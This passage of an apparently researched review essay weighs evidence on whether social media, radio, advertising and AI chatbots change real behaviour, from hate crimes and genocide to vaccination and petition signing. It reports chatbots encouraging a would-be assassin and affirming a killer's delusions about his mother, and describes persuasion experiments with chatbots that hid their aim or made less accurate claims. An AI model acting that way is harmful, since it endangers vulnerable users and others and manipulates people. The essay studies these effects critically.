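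Müller and Schwarz also used a nonpolitical measure of Facebook use, the number of local people active on Nutella's German Facebook page, and got similar results. Critics mocked this measure, and Cowen pointed out that the researchers could locate only 21,915 Nutella users, or about five per municipality. Schwarz answered that no perfect measure existed and that they would have used local data on Facebook use if there had been any. The choice of Nutella is less of a problem than it sounds, because an imprecise measure would normally hide an effect rather than create one.

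Other critics thought the results looked too tidy. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* quotes the statistician Dean Eckles, who noted that the draft included robustness checks for its correlations but not for its outage results. It also reports that the researchers had already lowered the 50% figure to 35%. The random outages in the 2019 draft partly address Eckles's concern, and the study later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

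One of Cowen's objections was that even if the outages did reduce violence, this would suggest that people used Facebook to organise attacks, as they might once have used the telephone, not that it had made them racist. Müller and Schwarz found no statistically significant effect on incidents at demonstrations, which would seem to count against this explanation, but such incidents were rare. Relative to how often they happened, the estimated increase was about a third, much the same as for property damage, so the study doesn't show whether Facebook had less effect on incidents at demonstrations than on other incidents.

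Germany's NetzDG law fines platforms that fail to remove hateful posts. A later study, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024), estimated that the law reduced anti-refugee hate crimes by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media, a tiny effect compared with the outage results. Both findings could be right, since the law removed only some content and left users' contacts in place, while the outages cut off the whole platform, but the smaller effect is easier to believe.

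### Twitter and Donald Trump's tweets

*From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2022) examines whether Twitter contributed to a rise in anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States. The number of such crimes recorded by the FBI roughly doubled between 2010–14 and 2015–17. Müller and Schwarz used the same festival instrument as the voting study and found that the increase was 32% larger in counties with one standard deviation more Twitter use.

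The researchers measured Twitter use on a logarithmic scale, so an increase of one standard deviation means nearly six times as many users. By the same estimate, 10% more users would be associated with an increase of only about 1.5% in crimes. These percentages apply to the number of crimes plus one, because the researchers added one to each count before taking logarithms, as in the VK protest study. A method designed for counts gave similar results.

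Counties with more festival sign-ups had no unusual trend in anti-Muslim hate crime before Trump launched his campaign in June 2015. They also had no unusual change in property crimes such as car theft, as they might have if crime in general had risen. Akhtar, Hoang-Le and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, reproduced the 32% figure but found a weaker relationship when they gave more weight to counties with more people. Their replication confirms the calculations but does not test whether the festival instrument is valid.

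Müller and Schwarz also studied Trump's own tweets. Anti-Muslim hate crimes were more common after days when he tweeted more about Muslims, but terrorist attacks or other news could have caused both the tweets and the crimes. To separate the effect of the tweets from that of the news, the researchers used Trump's golf days as an instrument. He played on 92 days in 2017, a quarter of the year, and posted 15 of the 34 tweets that the researchers classified as negative about Muslims on those days. He tweeted about as often overall on golf days as on other days.

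According to this analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in Trump's tweets about Muslims led to about 50% more anti-Muslim hate crimes two days later. That estimate is 18 times as large as the plain correlation, and it depends on a small number of tweets in a single year. The researchers chose the two-day delay after seeing that the correlation peaked there, which makes a false positive more likely. They describe the analysis as only suggestive. The tweets were also followed by more mentions of Muslims on cable news, so any effect on violence may have come partly through television.

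### Places that were already hostile

The link between Twitter use and hate crime appeared only in counties where the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremism, had identified at least one hate group. Petrova and colleagues similarly estimated that wider use of VK in Russia led to more ethnic hate crimes only in cities where nationalist sentiment was already strong. They used the same founder-classmate instrument as the protest study, so the doubts about it also apply here.

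The Russian study also included a national survey experiment, which suggests that social media doesn't only activate people who are already hostile. The experiment indicated that VK had made people more xenophobic, especially young, male and less-educated people. Both findings make sense if VK made people slightly more hostile everywhere, but only cities with an active nationalist scene had people close enough to violence for a slight increase in hostility to matter.

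In the Russian study, the effect was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that VK helped attackers find one another. In the American study, the effect came entirely from crimes with a single perpetrator, so coordination is a less likely explanation. VK users mostly connected with people they knew, while public figures could reach millions of strangers on Twitter. An AI system that only generated messages would be more like the American case, though neither study tested the effects of AI-written content.

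*Born for a Storm* (Karell, Linke and colleagues, 2023) studied Parler, a social network popular with the American hard right. It compared American metropolitan areas and smaller towns month by month from January 2020 to January 2021, when Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. More hard-right social media activity in an area was associated with more hard-right unrest there afterwards. Karell and colleagues concluded from users' posts and the responses to them that the platform changed people's sense of what was acceptable and made them willing to join in things they had once considered taboo.

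Their analysis accounted for lasting differences between areas and for events that affected the whole country in a given month. But it had no outage or other accident that changed people's access to Parler, so a local dispute over lockdown rules or a police shooting could have increased Parler activity and then, a few weeks later, unrest. Changed norms are a plausible explanation, but this evidence is weaker than a good natural experiment would provide.

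The riots in England and Northern Ireland in the summer of 2024 show why even that may not be possible. After a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport on 29 July, posts falsely claimed that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat. Rioting began in Southport the next evening. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to name the attacker, who was born in Cardiff, but the worst rioting came that weekend, when rioters attacked hotels housing asylum seekers. Either many people did not believe the correction, or the false claim was no longer the main reason for the riots.

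No study seems to have isolated how much social media contributed to the disorder. The claim spread nationwide within hours, so there were hardly any unexposed towns to use as a comparison. A 2025 police inspectorate review found that online posts had played a part, but it also pointed to deprivation and falling trust in the police. It found no convincing evidence that any one group had planned the disorder.

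### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

The strongest evidence that propaganda can increase mass violence comes from radio. In 1994 the station RTLM called for the extermination of Rwanda's Tutsi minority before and during the genocide. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages with and without the signal by how many people the authorities later prosecuted for taking part in the killing.

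More people took part in the violence in villages that could receive the station, both as militia members and as ordinary civilians. The study attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the total, to the broadcasts. That is an enormous number of people, but the estimate also implies that about nine in ten perpetrators would have taken part without the station.

The broadcasts also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that these spillovers caused more militia violence than the direct effect did. Simply comparing villages with and without a signal would therefore underestimate the station's influence, because violence also rose in villages without one.

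The political scientist Scott Straus argued in 2007 that the radio station RTLM was not a main cause of the Rwandan genocide. He examined where people could hear the station and how the timing of its most extreme broadcasts compared with that of the violence, and he interviewed convicted perpetrators. Most of them said that local leaders or groups of men from the area had recruited them in person. Straus concluded that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence that included a civil war and government-organised killing.

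These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a 10% share is compatible with most recruitment having been face to face. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* adds that comparing villages cannot disprove Straus's point about context. All the villages were in the same country during the same war, so the comparison shows what radio added to a genocide but not what it would have done in peacetime.

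The measures are also imperfect. A reception map shows who could have listened, and later critics have questioned whether it reliably indicates who did. Prosecutions depend on survivors and neighbours who are able and willing to accuse someone. Terrain that blocks a radio signal may also make a village harder for militias to reach. The study adjusts for features such as altitude and distance to roads, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

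### Small numbers of very serious acts

Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 100 of whom carry out a violent political attack in a typical year. If a new source of propaganda increased that number by 35%, there would be 35 more attackers, or one additional attacker for every 1.4 million adults. Their attacks could kill many people and provoke retaliation; the riots of 2024 followed an attack by one person.

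No opinion experiment could detect an effect like this directly. Among 10,000 participants, the expected number of additional attackers would be 0.007. Even if a trial were ethical, researchers would need to follow about 75 million people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is three times the country's adult population. An effect can therefore matter a great deal and still be far too small for a trial to find. This is the case in the difficulty model, where the same small push produces the largest relative increase in the hardest acts.

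Müller and Schwarz told the *New York Times* that the effect accounted for about a tenth of anti-refugee violence in Germany. This would be about 330 incidents in just over two years, in a country of more than 80 million people. If the share was the same for every type of incident, about 75 of them were assaults or arson. Cowen thought this figure gave a fairer picture than the 50% in the headline. Neither figure is misleading by itself, but the percentage doesn't show how many people were attacked, and the total could make a serious rise in danger for refugees look trivial.

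Selecting significant results exaggerates effects in reviews of persuasion experiments, and the problem is bigger when the data contain few attacks. Published estimates of the effect on violence are therefore probably too high on average, though this doesn't mean the true effect is zero.

Reporting can distort the results in either direction. In the United States, a police officer has to decide that a crime may have been motivated by prejudice, and then a specially trained officer reviews it. Many hate crimes never reach the FBI's figures. Twitter could also have changed how often people reported such crimes. Müller and Schwarz cite a national survey in which victims of hate crime were, if anything, slightly less likely to go to the police after 2015. This is reassuring, but the survey doesn't show whether reporting changed in the counties with the most Twitter users. In their German study,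 they repeated the internet-outage analysis using only incidents from official sources, and the result held.

Better crime records would still not show what the attackers had read. In Germany, 95% of the attacks took place in municipalities where the researchers had found at least one AfD page user, but larger towns are more likely to have both AfD users and attacks, so the overlap does not show that any of those users attacked anyone. The attackers may not have used Facebook, and may have heard about a post from a friend or been responding to something else. To connect a particular message with a particular attack, investigators have to look at the attacker's own communications.

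### Attackers who had talked to chatbots

Chatbots often leave a complete record of their conversations with users. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who had entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. Prosecutors later told the court that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion on the chatbot app Replika. When he said he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed, and it encouraged him when he talked about his plan.

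The chatbot did nothing to discourage Chail, but it may not have given him the idea. He wanted revenge for a 1919 massacre by British troops in India, and before he began using the app he had applied for military and police jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. He was also psychotic at the time of the attack. The judge concluded that he had thought about killing before he became psychotic, and sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. It is unclear whether the chatbot strengthened his resolve or whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

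In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had posted videos of long conversations in which ChatGPT agreed with his delusions, including his belief that his mother was spying on him. His mother's estate sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had worsened his paranoia and directed it at her. Chatbot influence is more plausible here than in Chail's case because the conversations concerned the person he killed. But a complaint presents only one side's argument, and severe paranoia sometimes leads people to kill relatives without any chatbot involved.

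After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of content related to violence. It had not told the police at the time because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The ban suggests that the conversations could have served as a warning, but it does not show that they made the attack more likely. A person who already intends to kill may talk about it to a chatbot for the same reason others have written about it in a diary.

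In all three cases, nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the chatbot. Collecting more cases does not solve this. If 30% of adults in a country have long conversations with chatbots, then about 30 of every 100 attackers will have done so even if chatbots have no effect on violence, and that number will rise as more people use chatbots. These cases are also easier to find, because a chat log survives as evidence, while a spoken conversation with a friend usually leaves no record.

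Researchers could learn more by comparing attackers with similar people who had not attacked anyone. Suppose 45 of 100 attackers had talked to a chatbot at length, compared with 30 of 100 non-attackers matched for age, sex and psychiatric history. The odds of having done so would be about 1.9 times as high among the attackers (45/55 divided by 30/70). Such a comparison would show whether long chatbot conversations were more common among attackers, but it would not prove that chatbots were responsible, since lonely or obsessive people may be more likely both to confide in a chatbot and to become violent.

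Court cases also leave out anyone whom a chatbot talked out of an attack. If a chatbot encouraged 10 people to commit violence and dissuaded 20, the courts would see only the first group. The chat transcripts are still useful to developers because they show how a chatbot responded to someone who described a plan to kill. A developer can fix a dangerous response without first proving that it caused a death.

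## Effects on health behaviour

Researchers can try to encourage vaccination, unlike violence, and it is common enough to count. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health organisations spent tens of millions of dollars on social media advertising, and several teams randomised who saw it. Some teams then measured what people believed, while others used official records to see what people did.

### Doctors' videos before the holidays

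In November 2020, American health authorities advised people to stay at home for Thanksgiving. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors and nurses could persuade people to follow that advice. The doctors and nurses recorded 20-second videos on their phones, and the researchers paid Facebook to show the videos in 13 states. They reached about 12 million users before Thanksgiving (35% of Facebook users in the targeted areas) and 23 million before Christmas (66%).

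The team randomised both counties and zip codes, because it had phone-location data only by county but infection counts by zip code. It assigned 820 counties to a high- or low-intensity campaign, then showed the videos in three-quarters of the zip codes in high-intensity counties and a quarter of those in low-intensity counties.

In the three days before each holiday, the distance people travelled, as a percentage of the normal distance in February 2020, was 0.99 percentage points lower in high-intensity counties (95% interval 0.37 to 1.62). In the two weeks starting five days after each holiday, zip codes that received the videos recorded 3.5% fewer infections than those that did not (0.7% to 6.2%). The share of people who left home on the holiday itself did not change.

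The travel figure understates the effect of full coverage, because coverage differed between the two groups of counties in only half of their zip codes. If the effect is proportional to coverage, showing the videos everywhere would reduce travel by about 2 points. That is a large reduction for videos that few people watched. At Christmas only 1.4% of showings lasted 15 seconds or more, so fewer than 5% of the users reached can have seen most of a video. To produce the whole reduction alone, those people would have had to cut their travel by well over half. Either briefly seeing a doctor say "stay home" led many others to travel less, or the true effect is near the bottom of the interval.

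The fall in infections also looks large next to such a small change in travel, possibly because the Thanksgiving video asked anyone who did visit family to wear a mask, which could prevent infections without keeping people at home. The videos may also have changed who got tested, which would affect the official counts. An existing difference between the two groups of zip codes is an unlikely explanation, because their infection rates were similar before the campaigns.

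The trial is good evidence that online advertising can change behaviour. It did not measure beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the videos persuaded people or mobilised those who were already worried.

### The price of a changed belief

*Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) has far more data on beliefs but none on individual behaviour. It pools 819 randomised experiments from 376 vaccine campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. The campaigns cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. In each experiment, Meta surveyed some users who had seen the advertisements and some it had prevented from seeing them.

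The advertisements raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points (95% interval about 0.4 to 0.7), from a baseline of 55.7%. An effect this small is almost impossible to detect in one campaign. Only 99 of the 819 experiments had results that were significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about 82.

The cost was $3.41 for each person whose survey answers changed. Athey and colleagues also estimated a cost of $5.68 per additional vaccination, but they assumed, and did not measure, how many vaccinations would follow from changed answers. American counties with more favourable survey answers also had higher vaccination rates, with a correlation of 0.6, so they assumed that changing ten people's answers would lead to six more vaccinations and divided $3.41 by 0.6.

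They acknowledge that this assumption could fail, for example if an advertisement's effect fades quickly. Differences between counties also reflect lasting differences in politics and trust in medicine, which influence both what people say about vaccines and whether they get them. An advertisement that changes someone's survey answer leaves most of those influences unchanged.

The campaigns had their largest effect on the share of people who said they knew how to get a vaccine, which rose by 1.23 points. Willingness to have one rose by only 0.10 points, with an interval from about −0.7 to 0.9. If the campaigns affected willingness at all, the cost based on that answer alone would be $17.14 per person influenced, or about $29 per vaccination using the same conversion. But telling people where to go could lead to vaccinations among those who were already willing.

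One of the four researchers worked for Meta and owned its stock, and two others had received money from the company. But Meta's involvement also means that the data cover nearly every such experiment on its platforms, so the average does not depend on which results people chose to publish.

*Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico*, published in 2026, analysed Meta's surveys for five campaigns. Belief that vaccination is important rose by 1.4 to 3.2 points in three of the four campaigns whose surveys asked about it. As in earlier work, the surveys could not show whether more people got vaccinated.

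### Campaigns checked against vaccination records

Several members of the team behind the holiday videos later tested vaccination advertising. Ho, Breza and colleagues, in *The impact of large-scale social media advertising campaigns on COVID-19 vaccination*, ran trials in the United States and France in the winter of 2021–22, again using Facebook videos by doctors and nurses. In some areas the videos answered common doubts about the vaccine. In others they asked viewers to encourage their friends to get vaccinated. A third version, used only in the United States, asked viewers to recruit their most influential friends to do the same.

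None of these approaches had a detectable effect. The American counties that received the videos about common doubts had an estimated 2.3% fewer new first doses during the campaign than the control group, with a 95% interval from 10% fewer to 5.5% more. Even the top of that interval would mean only about 13 extra vaccinations per 10,000 residents. The upper limits were 16 and 8 for the two approaches that relied on friends, and about 2 in France.

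The videos reached 17.8 million people in the United States and 11.5 million in France, and users watched them longer than the holiday videos. But only 0.6% of American users clicked through to the study's website, and five people there signed up as "vaccine ambassadors".

Ho and colleagues suggest that by then, few unvaccinated people were still open to persuasion. France had made life difficult for unvaccinated people since the previous summer, so those who still hadn't had a dose were probably determined not to. The Omicron variant was also spreading, and it seemed to cause milder illness than earlier variants and to infect vaccinated people more easily, which weakened the case for a first dose.

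These results make the figure of $5.68 per vaccination look too low. If a campaign reached half of a population and had the average effect on beliefs that Athey and colleagues found, their conversion from beliefs to vaccinations would predict about 17 extra vaccinations per 10,000 people. That is above most of Ho and colleagues' limits and far above the French one. The conversion may have worked better early in 2021, when many willing people had not yet had a dose.

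Trials elsewhere also found weak or undetectable effects on vaccination. UNICEF's advertisements in Ukraine did not increase vaccination coverage, according to *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage*. In Nigeria, *Randomised experimental evaluation of a social media campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccination* found less hesitancy among people assigned to a campaign, but the increase in vaccinations was not statistically significant.

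### Donald Trump's endorsement

Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) reported a much better return from a trial in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*. They made a 27-second advertisement from news clips of Trump recommending the vaccine. In October 2021 they spent almost $100,000 showing it on YouTube in about half of 2,168 American counties with low vaccination rates. They estimated that it led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average treated county, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar each.

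The standard error was 79, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. Larsen and colleagues reported a P value of 0.097 from a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect in only one direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.19.

The estimate also depends on a change to the preregistered analysis. The political scientist Adam Zelizer pointed this out to the statistician Andrew Gelman, who published the criticism in *Their signal-to-noise ratio was low* (2024). The original analysis gave an increase of about 10 vaccinations per county. The figure rose to 103 after the researchers changed the analysis to allow for faster growth in vaccinations in counties with more people.

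This adjustment was reasonable because, by chance, the treated counties had about 3,200 fewer residents on average than the control counties. The working paper *Counter-stereotypical Messaging and Partisan Cues* (Larsen, Hetherington and colleagues, 2022) reports that counties recorded 275 more vaccinations after the campaign began for every additional 10,000 residents. The treated counties would therefore have recorded roughly 88 fewer vaccinations even if the advertisement had done nothing, which explains nearly all of the increase from 10 to 103. But the researchers decided on the adjustment after the campaign, and other reasonable choices give weaker results. When they analysed the share of residents vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight, the estimate was no larger than its standard error.

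Larsen and colleagues defend the one-tailed test by arguing that a pro-vaccine message would not put people off vaccination. However, *Endorsements vs. information* found in an October 2020 survey that Trump's endorsement reduced Americans' stated intention to have the vaccine by about 9 percentage points, while one from Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, increased it by 5.5. A backlash was less likely by October 2021, since 91% of Democrats had already had the vaccine. Even so, Gelman's advice to report the uncertainty and stop looking for significance seems right. The advertisement is cheap enough that a health department could reasonably pay for it, but the trial does not establish that it works.

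The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. About 6 million people saw the advertisement, so 104,000 vaccinations would mean that it led roughly one viewer in 60 to get vaccinated, even though only 12% of showings ran to the end.

### A chatbot for parents

In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot rather than an advertisement. HPV is the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. In the parts of China they studied, parents had to pay for the vaccine themselves. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database of official health information, including where and how to book a vaccination. Users could talk to an "expert" persona, which gave detailed answers with references, or to a warmer "nurse" persona.

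The researchers randomised 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui province. Parents of girls in half of the classes received a link to the chatbot, and parents in the other half received only the usual local vaccine promotion. The analysis covers 2,671 parents whose daughters had neither received nor booked the vaccine.

| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot | Usual promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter had the vaccine or an appointment | 7.1% (92 of 1,294) | 1.8% (25 of 1,377) |
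| Daughter had the vaccine | 1.3% (17) | 0.1% (1) |
| Parent consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent was willing to vaccinate | 70.9% (74.3% before) | 68.1% (72.1% before) |

Most of the difference in the main outcome comes from appointments, which parents reported themselves. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records, but there were only 18. They could confirm that 81% of parents in the chatbot group had used the chatbot. If the other 19% did not use it, the persuasion rate is about 7% for vaccinations and appointments together and 1.5% for vaccinations alone. Some of the appointments probably led to vaccinations later, because the version of the vaccine most parents preferred was scarce and could take six months or more to get.

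The chatbot seems to have mobilised parents who were already willing, rather than making more parents willing. Nearly three-quarters were willing at the start but had not acted. Willingness then fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them, although the researchers counted every parent who had booked or vaccinated as willing, which should have favoured the chatbot group. Confidence in the vaccine did not differ significantly either.

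The chatbot may have removed some smaller obstacles to vaccination, though it could not make the vaccine cheaper or easier to find. Parents' scores on a ten-question test about HPV and its vaccine rose by 0.7 points more in the chatbot group than in the other group. Nearly nine in ten users asked about safety and side effects, and many asked about cost and appointments. A willing parent might put off booking because of a worry about side effects, and an answer from the chatbot could settle that worry.

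As with the texting service Resistbot, conversation may not explain the whole effect. Coordinators sent parents in the chatbot group the link every four days, while the other group received no reminders. Most parents used the chatbot only once or twice, typically for about three minutes, so the repeated messages about the vaccine may have contributed to the effect.

### Why some messages led to action

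Doctors delivered both the successful holiday videos and the unsuccessful vaccination videos, and the American advertisements came from the same Facebook page, so a trusted source was not enough. Using doctors may still have helped, but neither trial compared them with other speakers. Larsen and colleagues chose Trump because 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in his advice on the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor. But they did not test the same message from another speaker, and the estimated effect was larger in counties where Trump had less support.

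A near date may have mattered more. Before Thanksgiving, millions of people had to decide within days whether to travel, while someone unvaccinated against COVID-19 in January 2022 could put off the injection indefinitely. Athey and colleagues describe text reminders in California that raised vaccination by 3.57 percentage points when they arrived a day after patients learned they were eligible, and by 1.06 points when they arrived a week later. But the keenest patients had probably booked before the later reminders. The holiday and vaccination campaigns also differed in who was left to influence, since most adults had already been vaccinated by 2022, and in the effort required, since cancelling a trip is easier than getting an injection.

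The chatbot may have succeeded because it made the next step easy. It could tell parents how to book, whereas the website linked from Ho and colleagues' advertisements mainly offered more videos to watch and share. However, Chinese parents considering a vaccine for their daughters were also very different from American and French adults who had refused one for a year. A trial could test this by sending the same message to people from the same population, while varying whether it includes a booking link, whether it comes from a doctor or a stranger, and how long before a deadline it arrives.

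## What AI conversations do to opinions and to actions

The chatbot for Chinese parents is one of the few AI systems whose effect on behavior researchers have tested. Two large studies, published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025, provide the best evidence of how much a chatbot can change people's stated opinions.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The average version of the chatbot moved them 9.4 points towards its side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points, or 26.1 points if they initially disagreed.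 A 200-word message from an AI model moved people only 6 or 7 points.

The researchers call these percentage points, but they are points on the answer scale. An effect of 10 means the average answer moved from, say, 50 to 60, not that one person in ten changed sides.

The chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. However, one version of GPT-4o was less accurate under the facts-and-evidence prompt, with about 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

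### Stated votes in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. That is larger than the effect of a typical political advertisement, but much smaller than the effect of the chatbots in the *Science* study on policy issues. Voters had firmer views of Trump than of most policies. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points.

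Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing a candidate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher among Americans who had talked to that candidate's chatbot than among those who had talked to the opponent's. The difference was 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 points in Poland, where the team ran similar experiments in 2025. These differences combine the effects of two chatbots pushing in opposite directions. The pro-Harris chatbot alone raised her share by 2.1 points compared with before the conversation.

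The American chatbots also raised the stated likelihood of voting among supporters of the candidate they promoted, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the increase came from people who had not already said they were certain to vote. In Canada the chatbots had no significant overall effect on this measure, and in Poland only one candidate's supporters became more likely to say they would vote.

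None of these experiments recorded a vote. One referee complained about this in the published review file for the *Nature* paper, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. Another asked how many people had switched candidates, since a Trump supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed very little.

### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the *Science* study, measured actions directly. They recruited 14,779 adults in the UK for two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, and some people took part in both. They randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs on farms. About four in five then talked to a chatbot instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest talked to one about a neutral topic, such as recycling.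 The conversations took about seven minutes.

Afterwards everyone could sign the petition. To sign, they had to open a separate form, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign and click the button. Only completed signatures counted, and they went to the real petition.

| Outcome | Effect in September 2025 | Effect in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
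| Share of own study bonus donated to the campaign group | +4.9 points | not measured |
| Chose the campaign group over another use for a donation | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | not measured |
| Support for the petition | +0.20 SD with a prompt to use facts about the issue, +0.07 SD with assorted other prompts | +0.15 SD |

The second experiment used some newer models, different prompts and two new petitions, so the larger effect on signing doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in those six months.

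The chatbot's effect on signing the petition was surprisingly large compared with its effect on support. In the bell-curve model of willingness, raising the share of people who sign by 19.7 points requires willingness to rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations, but support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. Experiments on health behaviour usually show the opposite pattern, with behaviour changing less than attitudes or intentions. Someone who saw only the petition study's opinion results would have badly underestimated what the chatbot could get people to do.

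The March experiment compared chatbots using eight approaches. One appealed to emotion and another to the regret people might feel if they did nothing. Three others appealed to people's view of themselves, led them through small commitments, or helped them plan when and how to act. Two relied on facts, either about the issue or about what one person's action could achieve. The eighth could use any of these approaches and raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Planning raised it by 21.2 points and small commitments by 20.6. Facts about the issue raised it the least, by 16.2.

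Even the worst approach therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of the best. The similarities between the eight approaches may have mattered more than their differences. All of them kept people talking about one petition for several minutes and encouraged them to sign it, while the control group talked about something else. The experiments had no group that received a short, plain request to sign, so they cannot show how much of the effect came from skilful persuasion and how much from being asked.

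### Why the best persuaders did not collect the most signatures

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the chatbots which changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. We would expect that pattern if people signed because their minds had been changed. In the September experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt. In March, it was 0.18 across the eight approaches.

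Correlations based on so few data points are very imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Pooling the two narrows the interval to about −0.37 to 0.51, which makes a strong relationship unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Each data point is also an estimate. The September experiment had only about 430 people per combination, enough to measure each effect on signing to within 4 or 5 percentage points. Errors of that size pull the correlation for any real relationship towards zero.

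Still, the same few data points showed that the more people said they had learned from a version of the chatbot, the more it changed their opinions, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. The small number of data points alone therefore doesn't explain the missing link very well.

The finding is about differences between versions of the chatbot. A developer who chose a version by its results in an opinion survey could easily pick the wrong one for collecting signatures. The finding doesn't rule out that individuals who came to support a petition were more likely to sign it.

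A better explanation is that persuasion and mobilisation affect different people, with opinions changing mainly among non-supporters and signing rising mainly among supporters. Suppose a group of 100 people has 40 supporters and 60 who are unconvinced. One chatbot raises each unconvinced person's support by half a point on a seven-point scale, which raises the group's average by 0.3 points, but none of them becomes keen enough to sign. Another chatbot changes nobody's mind but gets 15 supporters to sign. The campaign would be better off with the second chatbot, even though the first would score higher in an opinion survey.

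Supporters near the top of the scale have little room to move further up, so part of this pattern could be an artifact of the scale. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it did not explain the split. In the American election experiment, too, the chatbots changed preferences mostly among opponents and raised the stated likelihood of voting among supporters.

Two experiments with a few prompts each don't overturn O'Keefe's finding that messages that change attitudes more usually change behaviour more too. But their results may be an exception, because some of the chatbots gave people reasons while others helped them act on reasons they already had.

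### Raising money against professional fundraisers

The petition study could not show whether a human would have done as well as the chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made that comparison with donations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour, with prizes for the best. The canvassers competed against the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. After about ten minutes of text conversation, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

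People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their £1 bonus, or about 21p, than a control group that had discussed something unrelated (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0). People who had talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 points more, or about 7p (1.5 to 11.6). The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give something than the canvassers did, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

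The canvassers were used to talking to people, but here they had to type every message, with copying and pasting disabled. Speed mattered a great deal in the same team's experiments on opinions, where the AI beat champion debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

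They did not repeat that test with donations, so nobody knows whether a slower AI would have raised as much. The trial shows that a large effect on giving is possible in text, where an organisation can run thousands of AI conversations at once. It does not show that AI would do better than a canvasser on a doorstep.

### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers went back to the participants in all these experiments. On opinions, 2,782 people answered again, typically ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

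Most of the change in opinion seems to disappear within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If opinions kept fading at that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but in the other study 14% did. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and people.

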